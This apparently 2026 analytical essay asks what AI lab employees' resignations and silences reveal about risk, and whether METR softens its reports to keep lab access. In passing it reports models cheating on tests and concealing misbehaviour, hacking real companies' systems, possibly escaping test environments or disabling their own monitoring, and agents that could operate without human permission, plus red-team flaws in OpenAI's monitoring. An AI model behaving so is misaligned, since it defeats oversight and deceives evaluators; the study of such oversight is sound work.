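Zarkesh came to distrust the belief that Anthropic's rivals were so untrustworthy that it had to race them, not a belief that AI is safe. The company he joined talked constantly about catastrophe, and his letter credits it with raising awareness of AI's risks. Coxon, who left within weeks of Zarkesh, told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing on. Both describe a belief that helps staff feel better about building dangerous technology without making it seem any less dangerous.

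Zarkesh may have changed his mind for other reasons. He spent three months talking to people outside Anthropic, many of whom presumably disagreed with its strategy. They may have persuaded him with good arguments, or he may simply have picked up the views of the people around him. Like an employee who wants to think her work is good, he also had a motive to believe he was right to give up a senior job at Anthropic, and this gave him a new reason to believe that the company was doing harm.

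But he also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit in the letter for recent sacrifices, including letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying a major training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He says the company is now in an extraordinary position to do good. Someone who only wanted to justify resigning would probably have left this out.

### People who left with praise

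Some people leave labs without becoming more critical. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AI that was safe and beneficial. At that time, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Elon Musk's lawsuit later revealed that Sutskever had written a long memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever may have regained his confidence by the time he left, but his farewell is poor evidence of his full view of the company.

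John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, is a better example. He had taken over much of Leike's alignment work, and in August 2024, within three months of Leike's departure, he too moved to Anthropic. Leike had complained that his team struggled to get enough computing power, but Schulman said that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to alignment research. By then OpenAI had dropped the promise of silence from its standard papers. Anyone who heard from only one of the two men would have got a misleading idea of what departing staff thought.

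Neel Nanda, too, remained broadly a fan of Anthropic after leaving it. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, went back to their former employer, OpenAI, in January 2026. The three are unlikely to have returned if they had become convinced while they were away that OpenAI was intolerably dangerous.

Many moves have little to do with safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers changing labs for offers that were hard to refuse, or to get shares before a stock market listing. Even the eight people New York magazine chose to interview about leaving had different reasons. According to 虎嗅网, some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. They had known about AI's risks before they joined, but their trust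 in the companies and their leaders had changed.

### Who leaves, and when

Alarmed people are more likely to resign, and reporters are more likely to write about them when they do. Suppose 200 researchers leave the labs in a year, and ten of them turn out to be much more alarmed than they had sounded. If newspapers cover eight of those ten and two of the other 190, then 80% of the departures readers hear about will seem to show that labs suppress alarm, compared with 5% of all departures. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, in an industry that employs many thousands of people.

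Selection can also hide an effect. Zarkesh noted that few people leave Anthropic, so few have had his change of perspective. If he had never begun to doubt the company, he would probably still be there, and would never have discovered that his reasoning was biased. Colleagues who feel no doubts may have the same bias without knowing it. The number of people who report motivated belief after leaving is therefore very weak evidence of how common it is among those who stay.

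Events change people's minds too, whether or not they leave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared. Hours before Coxon's thread appeared, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Both men still worked at OpenAI. AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer, which gave everyone at the labs a reason to worry more. A fair comparison would subtract the change in what people who stayed said from the change in what people who left said, and for general warnings in September 2026 the difference would be small.

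Leaving also brings new incentives. Kokotajlo now runs a group that publishes AI forecasts, and Brundage founded one that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Both groups attract more support if people take AI risk seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed in April 2024 for leaking, published a paper on the coming of superintelligence and then started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth. Leike and Schulman joined one of OpenAI's competitors. Leaving did not make any of these five a neutral observer, though their beliefs may be the same as before.

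## What silence reveals about a researcher's view of risk

Most people who leave a lab never say anything in public about how safe it was. The more likely a former employee would have been to speak if she were alarmed, the more strongly her silence suggests that she isn't. If she would have kept quiet anyway, her silence is no evidence of whether she is alarmed.

### A former employee who says nothing

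Suppose that 1,000 people have left a lab, that 400 of them are seriously alarmed about its conduct, and that people who aren't alarmed never sound an alarm. Before hearing from one of the 1,000, an outsider should put the chance that she is alarmed at 40%.

If everyone is free to speak and half of the 400 alarmed researchers give a warning, the other 200 stay silent, along with the 600 calm ones. So 200 of the 800 silent researchers are alarmed, and knowing that a researcher is silent lowers the chance that she is alarmed from 40% to 25%.

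Now suppose that all 1,000 promised not to criticise the lab, and that only 5% of the alarmed people break the promise. Then 380 of the 980 silent people are alarmed. That is 39%, compared with 40% of the whole group, so silence is almost no evidence of whether someone is alarmed.

Outsiders may not know whether a particular person made such a promise, because OpenAI's agreement forbade people to mention it. If half of the 1,000 signed, and alarmed people were as likely to sign as calm ones, the answer falls in between.

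| Who promised not to criticise | Alarmed people who stay silent | All silent people | Chance that a silent person is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 800 | 25% |
| Everybody | 380 | 980 | 39% |
| Half, and outsiders can't tell which half | 290 | 890 | 33% |

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use a general rule that gives the same results. The rule is to multiply the odds that the researcher is alarmed by the chance of silence if she is alarmed divided by the chance of silence if she isn't. A 40% chance that she is alarmed means odds of 2 to 3. If she is free to speak, the multiplier is a half, which makes the odds 1 to 3, or 25%. If she has promised not to criticise, the multiplier is 0.95 and the odds hardly change.

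When the multiplier is exactly 1, silence is not evidence. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun, which is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it were there, so the lack of sightings is not evidence against it. If former employees never broke a promise of silence, their alarm would be just as undetectable.

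The result also depends on who signs. Alarmed people may be more likely to refuse, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. Suppose half of the 1,000 still sign, but the signers are 400 of the calm people and only 100 of the alarmed ones. Silence is then better evidence of calm, because most alarmed people are free to speak. The chance that a silent person is alarmed falls from 33% to 29%.

Knowing who signed helps a great deal in this case. Among the people who stayed silent, 19% of those who signed are alarmed, compared with 43% of those who refused. Refusing to sign is evidence of alarm, and here it outweighs the evidence against alarm from staying silent when free to speak.

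At OpenAI this effect was probably small. Most departing employees seem to have signed non-disparagement agreements, whatever they thought of the company, and some of those who didn't had reasons unrelated to alarm. One former employee wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he had left before any of his equity vested and had never been under one.

Alarmed people may also take a while to speak up. William Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's weak security about seven months after he resigned, and Shaya Zarkesh published his letter about Anthropic three months after leaving. If only a tenth of the alarmed people in the example speak within a month of leaving, a free person's silence at that point lowers the chance that she is alarmed only to about 38%.

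### Why silence can mean bad news

The example assumes that calm people never say anything, but in reality they can say that they are calm, and even OpenAI's agreement let people praise the company. If most calm people spoke up, silence would start to look like a bad sign. Two economists worked out the extreme case of this idea in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. He can't lie, because buyers will count them later and hold him to what he said, but he can be vague. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the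 box is empty. So he does best to state the true number, even if he is the only seller and will never sell to these buyers again.

The same reasoning could apply to labs. Suppose five labs run the same safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume each scored the average, 3. The lab with a 5 publishes to look better. The other four now average 2.5, so the lab with a 4 publishes too. The average falls again, so the lab with a 3 publishes, and then the lab with a 2. Outsiders can now tell that the silent lab scored 1.

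*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom says this requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. He left others to explore the case where the buyer can't detect this.

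Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, examined what happens when investors can't tell whether a company's managers have no news or are hiding bad news. Managers then disclose only some of what they know, because those with bad news can pass for managers with no news. A secret agreement can cause similar confusion, because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is barred from criticising her lab or has no criticism to make.

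The argument breaks down for former lab employees in other ways too:

- Buyers can count apples, but nobody can check a statement such as "I saw nothing that worried me". Grossman excludes claims like this from his argument, and gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world.
- Confidentiality agreements cover good news too, so a researcher whose lab did well in a secret test can't use the result to set herself apart.
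- Speaking has a cost when it might bring a lawsuit. Someone with a mixed view, who thought her lab was careful apart from one rushed test, may prefer to say nothing at all.
- Many people simply dislike publicity.

Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can also be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what her audience wants to hear. A former lab employee might next work for a rival lab, a government or a campaign group, and a strong statement in either direction could put one of them off. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Similarly, a researcher already known for her independence may see no need to announce that she is free to criticise a lab.

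The disclosure argument works better for labs than for people, since labs can publish test results that outsiders could check. Kwon's article suggests a way to catch a company that has held something back. Suppose a newspaper reports that a model escaped from its test environment, and the next day the lab releases a month-old internal report showing that the escape lasted only a few minutes. The release makes the incident look less serious, but it also shows that the lab had the report for a month without publishing it.

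Audiences are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could share private information with another or withhold it. Informed players tended to share good news and withhold bad news. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public gets almost no feedback on what silent lab employees thought, so it will probably give labs too much credit when employees stay silent.

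People seem to interpret silence better when they know why someone might keep quiet. Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to read about a politician who ignored a question about whether his government's tax reform had made the country richer. The participants took his silence as a sign that the reform had failed. They drew a stronger conclusion when he was the finance minister than when he was a junior politician who might not know the answer, and when he was in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked him in the street. But the experimenters had told them about the politician's job and the rules he was under, whereas before May 2024 most people wondering about the silence of former OpenAI staff didn't know about the agreement.

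### The canaries proposal

On 30 May 2024 a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which in effect tried to make the disclosure argument work. The idea came from "warrant canaries". American authorities can order a telecommunications company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to mention the order. Some companies therefore put a notice on their websites saying they have never received such an order. If one arrives, the company can take the notice down without breaking the order, and attentive readers infer that it has received one.

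The post asked former OpenAI employees who weren't under a nondisparagement agreement to say so publicly. Each statement would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. If two colleagues announce that OpenAI has released them and a third doesn't, readers have some reason to think the third is still under the agreement.

The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, based on a list of former staff that it called incomplete. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. According to a footnote, seven had publicly reported not being subject to the terms.

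The post was most concerned about former OpenAI staff who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations. It named five people in senior posts:

- Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute
- Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart
- Bilva Chandra, a senior AI policy adviser at NIST, the American standards agency
- Charlotte Stix, head of governance at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models
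- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic

Being on this list didn't mean that a person had signed. The post argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate or regulate AI while they were legally barred from criticising a leading lab, and it asked anyone who wasn't barred to speak up.

Some people did, and the post removed four names from the list. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the British institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed such a promise. Beth Barnes of METR said OpenAI had recently released her from hers. So of the nine people in senior posts whom the list had included at some point, at least three had never made the promise that readers might have suspected from their silence.

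A former colleague argued that Irving was clearly willing to disparage OpenAI, because he had posted a critical thread during its boardroom dispute in 2023. Someone replied that a person under an agreement might still criticise the company as far as he thought he could get away with. That worry was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

A commenter who wasn't a lawyer questioned the comparison with warrant canaries. Canaries work because the American government has much less power to make people say something false than to forbid them to speak. The commenter knew of no similar limit on private contracts, so a future agreement might require signers to say they had signed nothing, although a court might refuse to enforce it. The proposal's defenders answered that it relied on people speaking if they were free to, and didn't need everyone to post a notice in advance.

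Jacob Hilton, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI, objected to the post's concern about policy and evaluation staff. He argued that the agreement should matter less for them than for other people because they already avoid attacking companies for fear of looking partisan. He also thought that most of these jobs didn't involve criticising companies in public, and he would have been surprised if anyone had felt constrained in their official work.

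If Hilton is right, these people's silence was never much evidence of approval, with or without an agreement. In the worked example, the silence of an official who would speak publicly only 5% of the time, even if she were free to, is no more informative than the silence of someone who has promised to keep quiet. But the objection doesn't cover the rare occasion when an official decides she must criticise a company. Critics replied that a personal reason not to speak matters a great deal then, particularly if nobody else knows about it. Hilton agreed and said his first comment had come across too strongly. He added that an agreement does more damage when the person who signed it is more prominent and credible.

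The commenters also disagreed about what would show that someone had betrayed the public's trust. One suggested that she must have been in a position of trust, needed to make a judgement about OpenAI, and said something bland. There must also be other evidence that she probably knew something bad and withheld it because of the nondisparagement agreement, not ordinary confidentiality. A critic objected that outsiders can almost never get such evidence, because someone who is obliged to keep quiet looks the same as someone who has no complaints. The critic argued that people who discover a large undisclosed conflict of interest should therefore assume that it may have affected her.

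Both positions are sensible, but for different purposes. The demanding test is right for accusing a named person of dishonesty. A reader who only wants to know how far to rely on an official's silence doesn't need to prove anything against the official. That reader should give the silence less weight as soon as they learn that an agreement may exist.

### Silence after release

Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, said in the discussion that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She said the vast majority of people who received a release email made no immediate public comment, which didn't surprise her. She thought anyone OpenAI had left out would probably have contacted her anonymously, and nobody had.

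Hilton offered several explanations. The release left some legal uncertainty, and OpenAI might still have other ways to retaliate. Some people were still deciding what to say. Most didn't want to be publicly associated with a controversy, and most had no wish to criticise their old employer, so the release made little difference to them. The secrecy clause may also have kept some people quiet, like the employee from 2017 who needed OpenAI's permission to say he had been released.

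A critic of the agreements accepted that ordinary former staff might not bother to comment, but was surprised that so few people in policy and evaluation jobs had done so. A promise not to criticise OpenAI that was still in force would seem to disqualify someone from most of those jobs, so the critic expected these people to want to say whether they were bound by one. The critic feared that OpenAI had released most people but not the most important ones. Piper guessed that the people in those jobs had either never signed or were now free to criticise the company. She made an exception for people with mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever.

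Piper's explanation is more likely for most people on the list. OpenAI would have gained little and risked another scandal by secretly leaving some people out after promising to release them. The removal of four names also shows that people in these jobs could be free for some time without saying so.

OpenAI's release of former employees from the agreement can serve as a rough test of how much criticism the agreement had suppressed. If 40% of 500 former employees had been alarmed about OpenAI, and half of those had spoken once released, about 100 critics would have appeared, but far fewer did. The "Right to Warn" letter, published less than two weeks after OpenAI promised the releases, had 13 signatories, some of whom worked for OpenAI at the time or had never worked there.

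Silence from most former staff could mean that few were alarmed, or that alarmed people rarely speak even when they are free to. Suppose that ten of 500 former staff criticise the company. This would happen if 20 were alarmed and half of them spoke, or if 200 were alarmed and only one in twenty spoke. About 2% of the silent people are alarmed in the first case, and about 39% in the second. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases by counting public critics, however long they wait. They would need to know what some of the silent people say in private.

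### Contentment, terror and the wrong subject

People who take a researcher's silence as a sign of contentment usually assume that an alarmed person would have spoken. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI shows that this assumption can be wrong. He first wrote only "I resigned", then publicly described his disagreements with the company within days.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a researcher's silence as proof of secret terror. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* retells an example from Robyn Dawes's book on rational choice. In February 1942 Earl Warren, a leading California politician, testified about the supposed danger from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting to strike together. The United States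 went on to intern Japanese Americans.

The absence of sabotage should have made Warren slightly less worried, because although saboteurs might have waited, people who weren't planning any sabotage were even more likely to commit none. The same reasoning applies to a quiet former employee. A secret agreement can explain why an alarmed person says nothing, but a calm person is even more likely to say nothing. In the worked example, no agreement, however strict, can raise the chance that a silent person is alarmed above the initial 40%.

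Silence suggests that a researcher is alarmed only when a calm researcher would have been more likely to speak. Suppose that everyone in the example has promised not to criticise the lab, but 30% of the calm people publicly praise it. Of the 800 people who say nothing, 380 (47.5%) are then alarmed, so silence is weak evidence of alarm. Silence can also be informative when someone has been asked a direct question. In May 2024 a forum user noted that former OpenAI employees repeatedly stayed silent when people asked whether they had signed a secret nondisclosure agreement. Someone who had signed nothing could easily have said so, and the user correctly inferred that such an agreement existed. The silence would not have justified inferring that those employees were also terrified.

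If a warning from a former employee would make a reader more worried, then hearing no warning must make her at least slightly less worried. She can't learn anything from what former employees do if she takes every warning as proof of danger and every silence as proof that someone was kept from speaking.

The third mistake is to confuse silence about a company with silence about AI. OpenAI's agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI, so it gave a former employee little reason to keep quiet about the danger of AI. If she never mentioned that danger, her silence about it was stronger evidence that she wasn't worried than her silence about the company was. But many people are silent on only one of the two subjects. Geoffrey Hinton said after leaving Google that the company had acted very responsibly, and he also thought that AI might wipe out humanity. Neel Nanda has warned that lab staff don't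 fully speak their minds in the media. That is a reason to be careful when interpreting their silence on either subject, but not to assume that they are hiding the same opinion on both.

### Ten silences under one contract

Ten quiet former employees may seem much more reassuring than one. Whether they are depends on why they are quiet.

Suppose ten people worked on a lab's safety tests and later left. An outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that the lab did something that would have alarmed all ten. If they are all free to speak, and each would independently have a 50% chance of speaking about it, the chance that all ten would stay silent is about one in a thousand, so their silence practically rules it out. If all ten have promised not to criticise the lab, and each would independently have a 5% chance of breaking the promise, there is a 60% chance that nobody would speak. Their silence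 then lowers the outsider's estimate only from 40% to about 29%.

The calculation is harder when the outsider thinks it equally likely that the lab made all ten people sign or none of them. Because all ten had the same paperwork, either all of them are free to speak or none is, and the correct estimate is about 17%. If she instead averaged the two possibilities for each person, as in the third row of the earlier table, and treated the ten silences as separate pieces of evidence, she would get only about 3%.

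Even this calculation probably makes the silence look too reassuring, because it assumes that each person decides alone whether to break her promise. Former colleagues watch one another, and if nobody has spoken, each may conclude that speaking is dangerous or that the problem wasn't as bad as she thought. They may also share a lawyer, a group of friends or a wish to work for the same few employers. Ten people who had left different labs on different terms would have fewer reasons in common for keeping quiet, so their silence about a danger they could all have seen would be stronger evidence that it wasn't serious.

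Piper's May 2024 report on the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement made the silence of hundreds of former employees a weaker reason for confidence in the company, because most of them had probably received much the same agreement. Before the report, each person's silence could look like a separate piece of evidence.

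## Evaluators who need a lab's permission to test its models

No lab can fire METR's researchers, and METR publishes its findings under its own name. But it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it, and it will want to test the developer's next model too. The worry that this makes evaluators too gentle rests on three premises:

1. An evaluator can't do its most important work without access that only the lab can give.
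2. The lab loses little by refusing.
3. An unflattering report makes a refusal more likely.

If all three are true, an evaluator that wants to keep working has a reason to soften what it writes, probably starting with marginal claims. If its tests showed a model switching off its own monitoring, it would publish that even if the lab objected, because finding such things is the reason for testing. But if its staff also thought the lab's safety team was badly organised, they could leave that out to avoid an argument and still defend every conclusion in the report.

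### What evaluators can find out on their own

An evaluator can download some models, as METR did with DeepSeek's and Qwen's, or wait until a closed model is released and use it as a customer. Either way, the evaluator can measure how well the model performs a task.

Most of what OpenAI gave METR for its June 2026 report on a model called GPT-5.6 Sol is unavailable to customers. METR received a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's practices, and information about incidents inside the company. METR's main worry about future models was that training might teach them to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving. It wrote that testing a model before release can't rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

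Evaluators with access to a model may still have limited time and information. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to evaluate on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it had been testing, and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later. Its conclusions also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR said it hadn't verified, including that the company had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misled METR, but a lab that wanted a weaker evaluation could get one by answering late or vaguely, without refusing access.

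The first premise is therefore true of only some questions. METR's early work mostly measured what models could do. It now also studies whether labs can control the AI agents they use internally, so it needs more cooperation from the labs than it used to.

### What a refusal costs the lab

Labs have mostly given evaluators access voluntarily. After the Hugging Face break-in, two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They also wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. OpenAI arranged a review with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the review as limited to particular questions about the model's behaviour, and METR said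 it wasn't a full investigation of the causes.

A reader commenting on a METR report that spring thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably right at the time, but it has since become more awkward for companies to refuse evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic recalled that it had committed in September to stronger outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

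Neither promise obliges Anthropic to keep working with METR. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its commercial partner, and in October it was talking to several other organisations. Having more evaluators should produce more independent opinions, but it also makes it easier for a lab to drop one it finds troublesome and still keep its promise. So a lab would now face real consequences for having no evaluator, but perhaps only minor ones for replacing its harshest.

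### Has criticism cost METR access?

Anthropic had a good opportunity to punish METR in 2026, after METR criticized its February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, METR (2026) thought a staff survey Anthropic had cited was little evidence of the overall level of risk.

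Anthropic then gave METR more access. Over the next six months, according to METR's *Updates*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report and assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of an employee.

This is evidence against the third premise, but it comes from only one company in an unusual year. The Hugging Face break-in and the open letters had made outside checks much more valuable to a lab that wanted the public's trust, and praise is worth more from an evaluator that has criticised the lab before. A company that can tolerate criticism is also more likely to invite an evaluator, so the labs that would react badly may be the ones that METR has never worked with.

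The evidence about OpenAI is harder to interpret. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the industry. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The two testers may have finished before Painter testified, so the dates don't prove that his testimony had no effect on METR's access.

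If Tomek Korbak is right about why OpenAI dismissed him, a lab can honour its agreement with an evaluator while making its staff afraid to talk to that evaluator. METR would then learn less without losing any formal access, and it might never find out what it had missed.

Outsiders might not hear about a company's withdrawal. In METR's largest exercise so far, which covered February and March 2026, any company could leave without METR telling the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. A company that expected a bad report would have had the most reason to leave, and if one did, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

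### Who had the last word on METR's reports

METR's terms have changed a good deal since 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center and tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later asked people not to describe that work as an audit. METR had done it under a confidentiality agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. OpenAI hadn't let it test the final version of GPT-4 or train the model further for particular tasks. Such training might have revealed abilities that ordinary testing missed.

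| Exercise | What the lab could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep the findings confidential | Report its findings to the labs |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2025 to June 2026 | Approve or block the text (OpenAI) | Publish freely what rested only on public information |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without explanation | Publish without approval, and mention redactions it thought highly relevant |
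| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Redact non-public information and decline requests | Say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

An approval right is a lab's contractual power to approve an evaluator's text before publication. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website. METR accepted the same condition for its reports on the next two OpenAI models. The second came out in June 2026, a month after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI took part without an approval right. METR's terms therefore depended on the company and the project, and didn't improve steadily.

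METR attached much the same explanation to the two later OpenAI reports. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not vet METR's conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, main points or tone because of OpenAI's review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat these evaluations as robust oversight.

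An informal understanding with a lab is less reassuring when an evaluator's findings are serious. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk in the areas it examined, so OpenAI had little reason to challenge the arrangement. A report that might have delayed a profitable release would have been a much better test, and the contract would have supported OpenAI if it had objected.

METR's Lucas Sato gave an unusually specific account of what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: some details and exact wording from its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He said the removals had not affected the report's conclusions or tone.

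The checklist is probably the most important of the three, because it recorded the assurances OpenAI gave METR. A reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether those assurances were firm or hedged. Going by Sato's description, the other two are hard to object to, although an outsider has to take his word for what the deleted passages contained.

Sato's list covers only what METR removed, so it also can't resolve the original worry. A writer who knows that a lab's lawyers will read her draft may choose a milder word before they see it. METR can then truthfully say that the lab changed nothing, and the writer may not remember having considered a stronger one.

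METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was unflattering even though OpenAI had the power to block it. METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had run with the same software, and that the model had some tendency to conceal misbehaviour. METR also said it was reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse.

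METR explained its reasoning and added that fewer visible problems in future models might be more worrying, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A suspicious reader could take METR's interpretation as a kind way to present bad news, but an evaluator writing merely to please OpenAI would not warn readers in advance against being impressed by a cleaner result.

### What METR says it left out

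The best evidence of softening comes from METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a good deal of information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, but it didn't need their approval.

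METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the exercise in several ways:

- It offered companies the option of leaving silently.
- It disputed redactions only when they passed a fairly high bar.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

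METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions. Its main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, though they couldn't yet make such an operation very hard to stop. It expected this to become easier for them within months.

METR gave reasonable grounds for leaving out claims. A careful evaluator with no ties to any lab would also drop a criticism it couldn't defend. But METR didn't say whether it was equally strict about compliments. If it cut ten weak criticisms and kept ten equally weak compliments, every cut would look sensible on its own, but the report as a whole would be too favorable.

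A claim can also matter for one question but not for another. METR was asking whether AI agents could escape human control. If its staff had noticed that one company mishandled complaints from its own safety team, that might have had little bearing on METR's question, but a regulator would have wanted to know.

The lack of comparisons may have been a greater loss to the public than any omitted claim. The report would be little help to a government deciding which of the four companies to inspect first, or to a researcher choosing an employer. Coming last in a published comparison gives a company a strong reason to improve, but also a strong reason not to take part next time. METR could reasonably think that an unranked report covering four companies was better than a report covering only one.

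This roughly fits the argument about access. The need for access seems to have affected marginal claims and the design of the exercise, but there is no sign it changed the main conclusion. METR's candour makes the account more believable, since an evaluator that cared only about the labs' goodwill would not have needed to publish it. However, only METR knows what it left out, so nobody else can judge whether the omitted claims were as marginal as it thought.

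METR wrote three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models when it had no access to protect, and twelve others in partnership with developers. Comparing how blunt the two groups are would be a weak test of whether the need for access softens METR's reports, because a difference could easily come from the models themselves. The three reports all date from the first half of 2025, and the models' makers had told METR nothing about their internal safety practices, so there was much less to be blunt about. A better test would be for METR to write about the same lab's models with and without the lab's help, and for readers who didn't know which reports were which to judge the tone.

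### Anthropic's redactions

The assessment of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 shows a different problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team had 11 weeks, examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR kept full control of its methods and conclusions.

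METR used that control to disagree with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a stated amount. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, and METR told its readers so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

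So METR doesn't seem to have softened its conclusions, but the public couldn't see most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

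Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This may be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because anyone who thinks AI development is moving dangerously fast should hesitate to publish ways to speed it up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A lab that also wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same explanation, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell the difference.

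A committee of the British Parliament tried to see METR's unredacted report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

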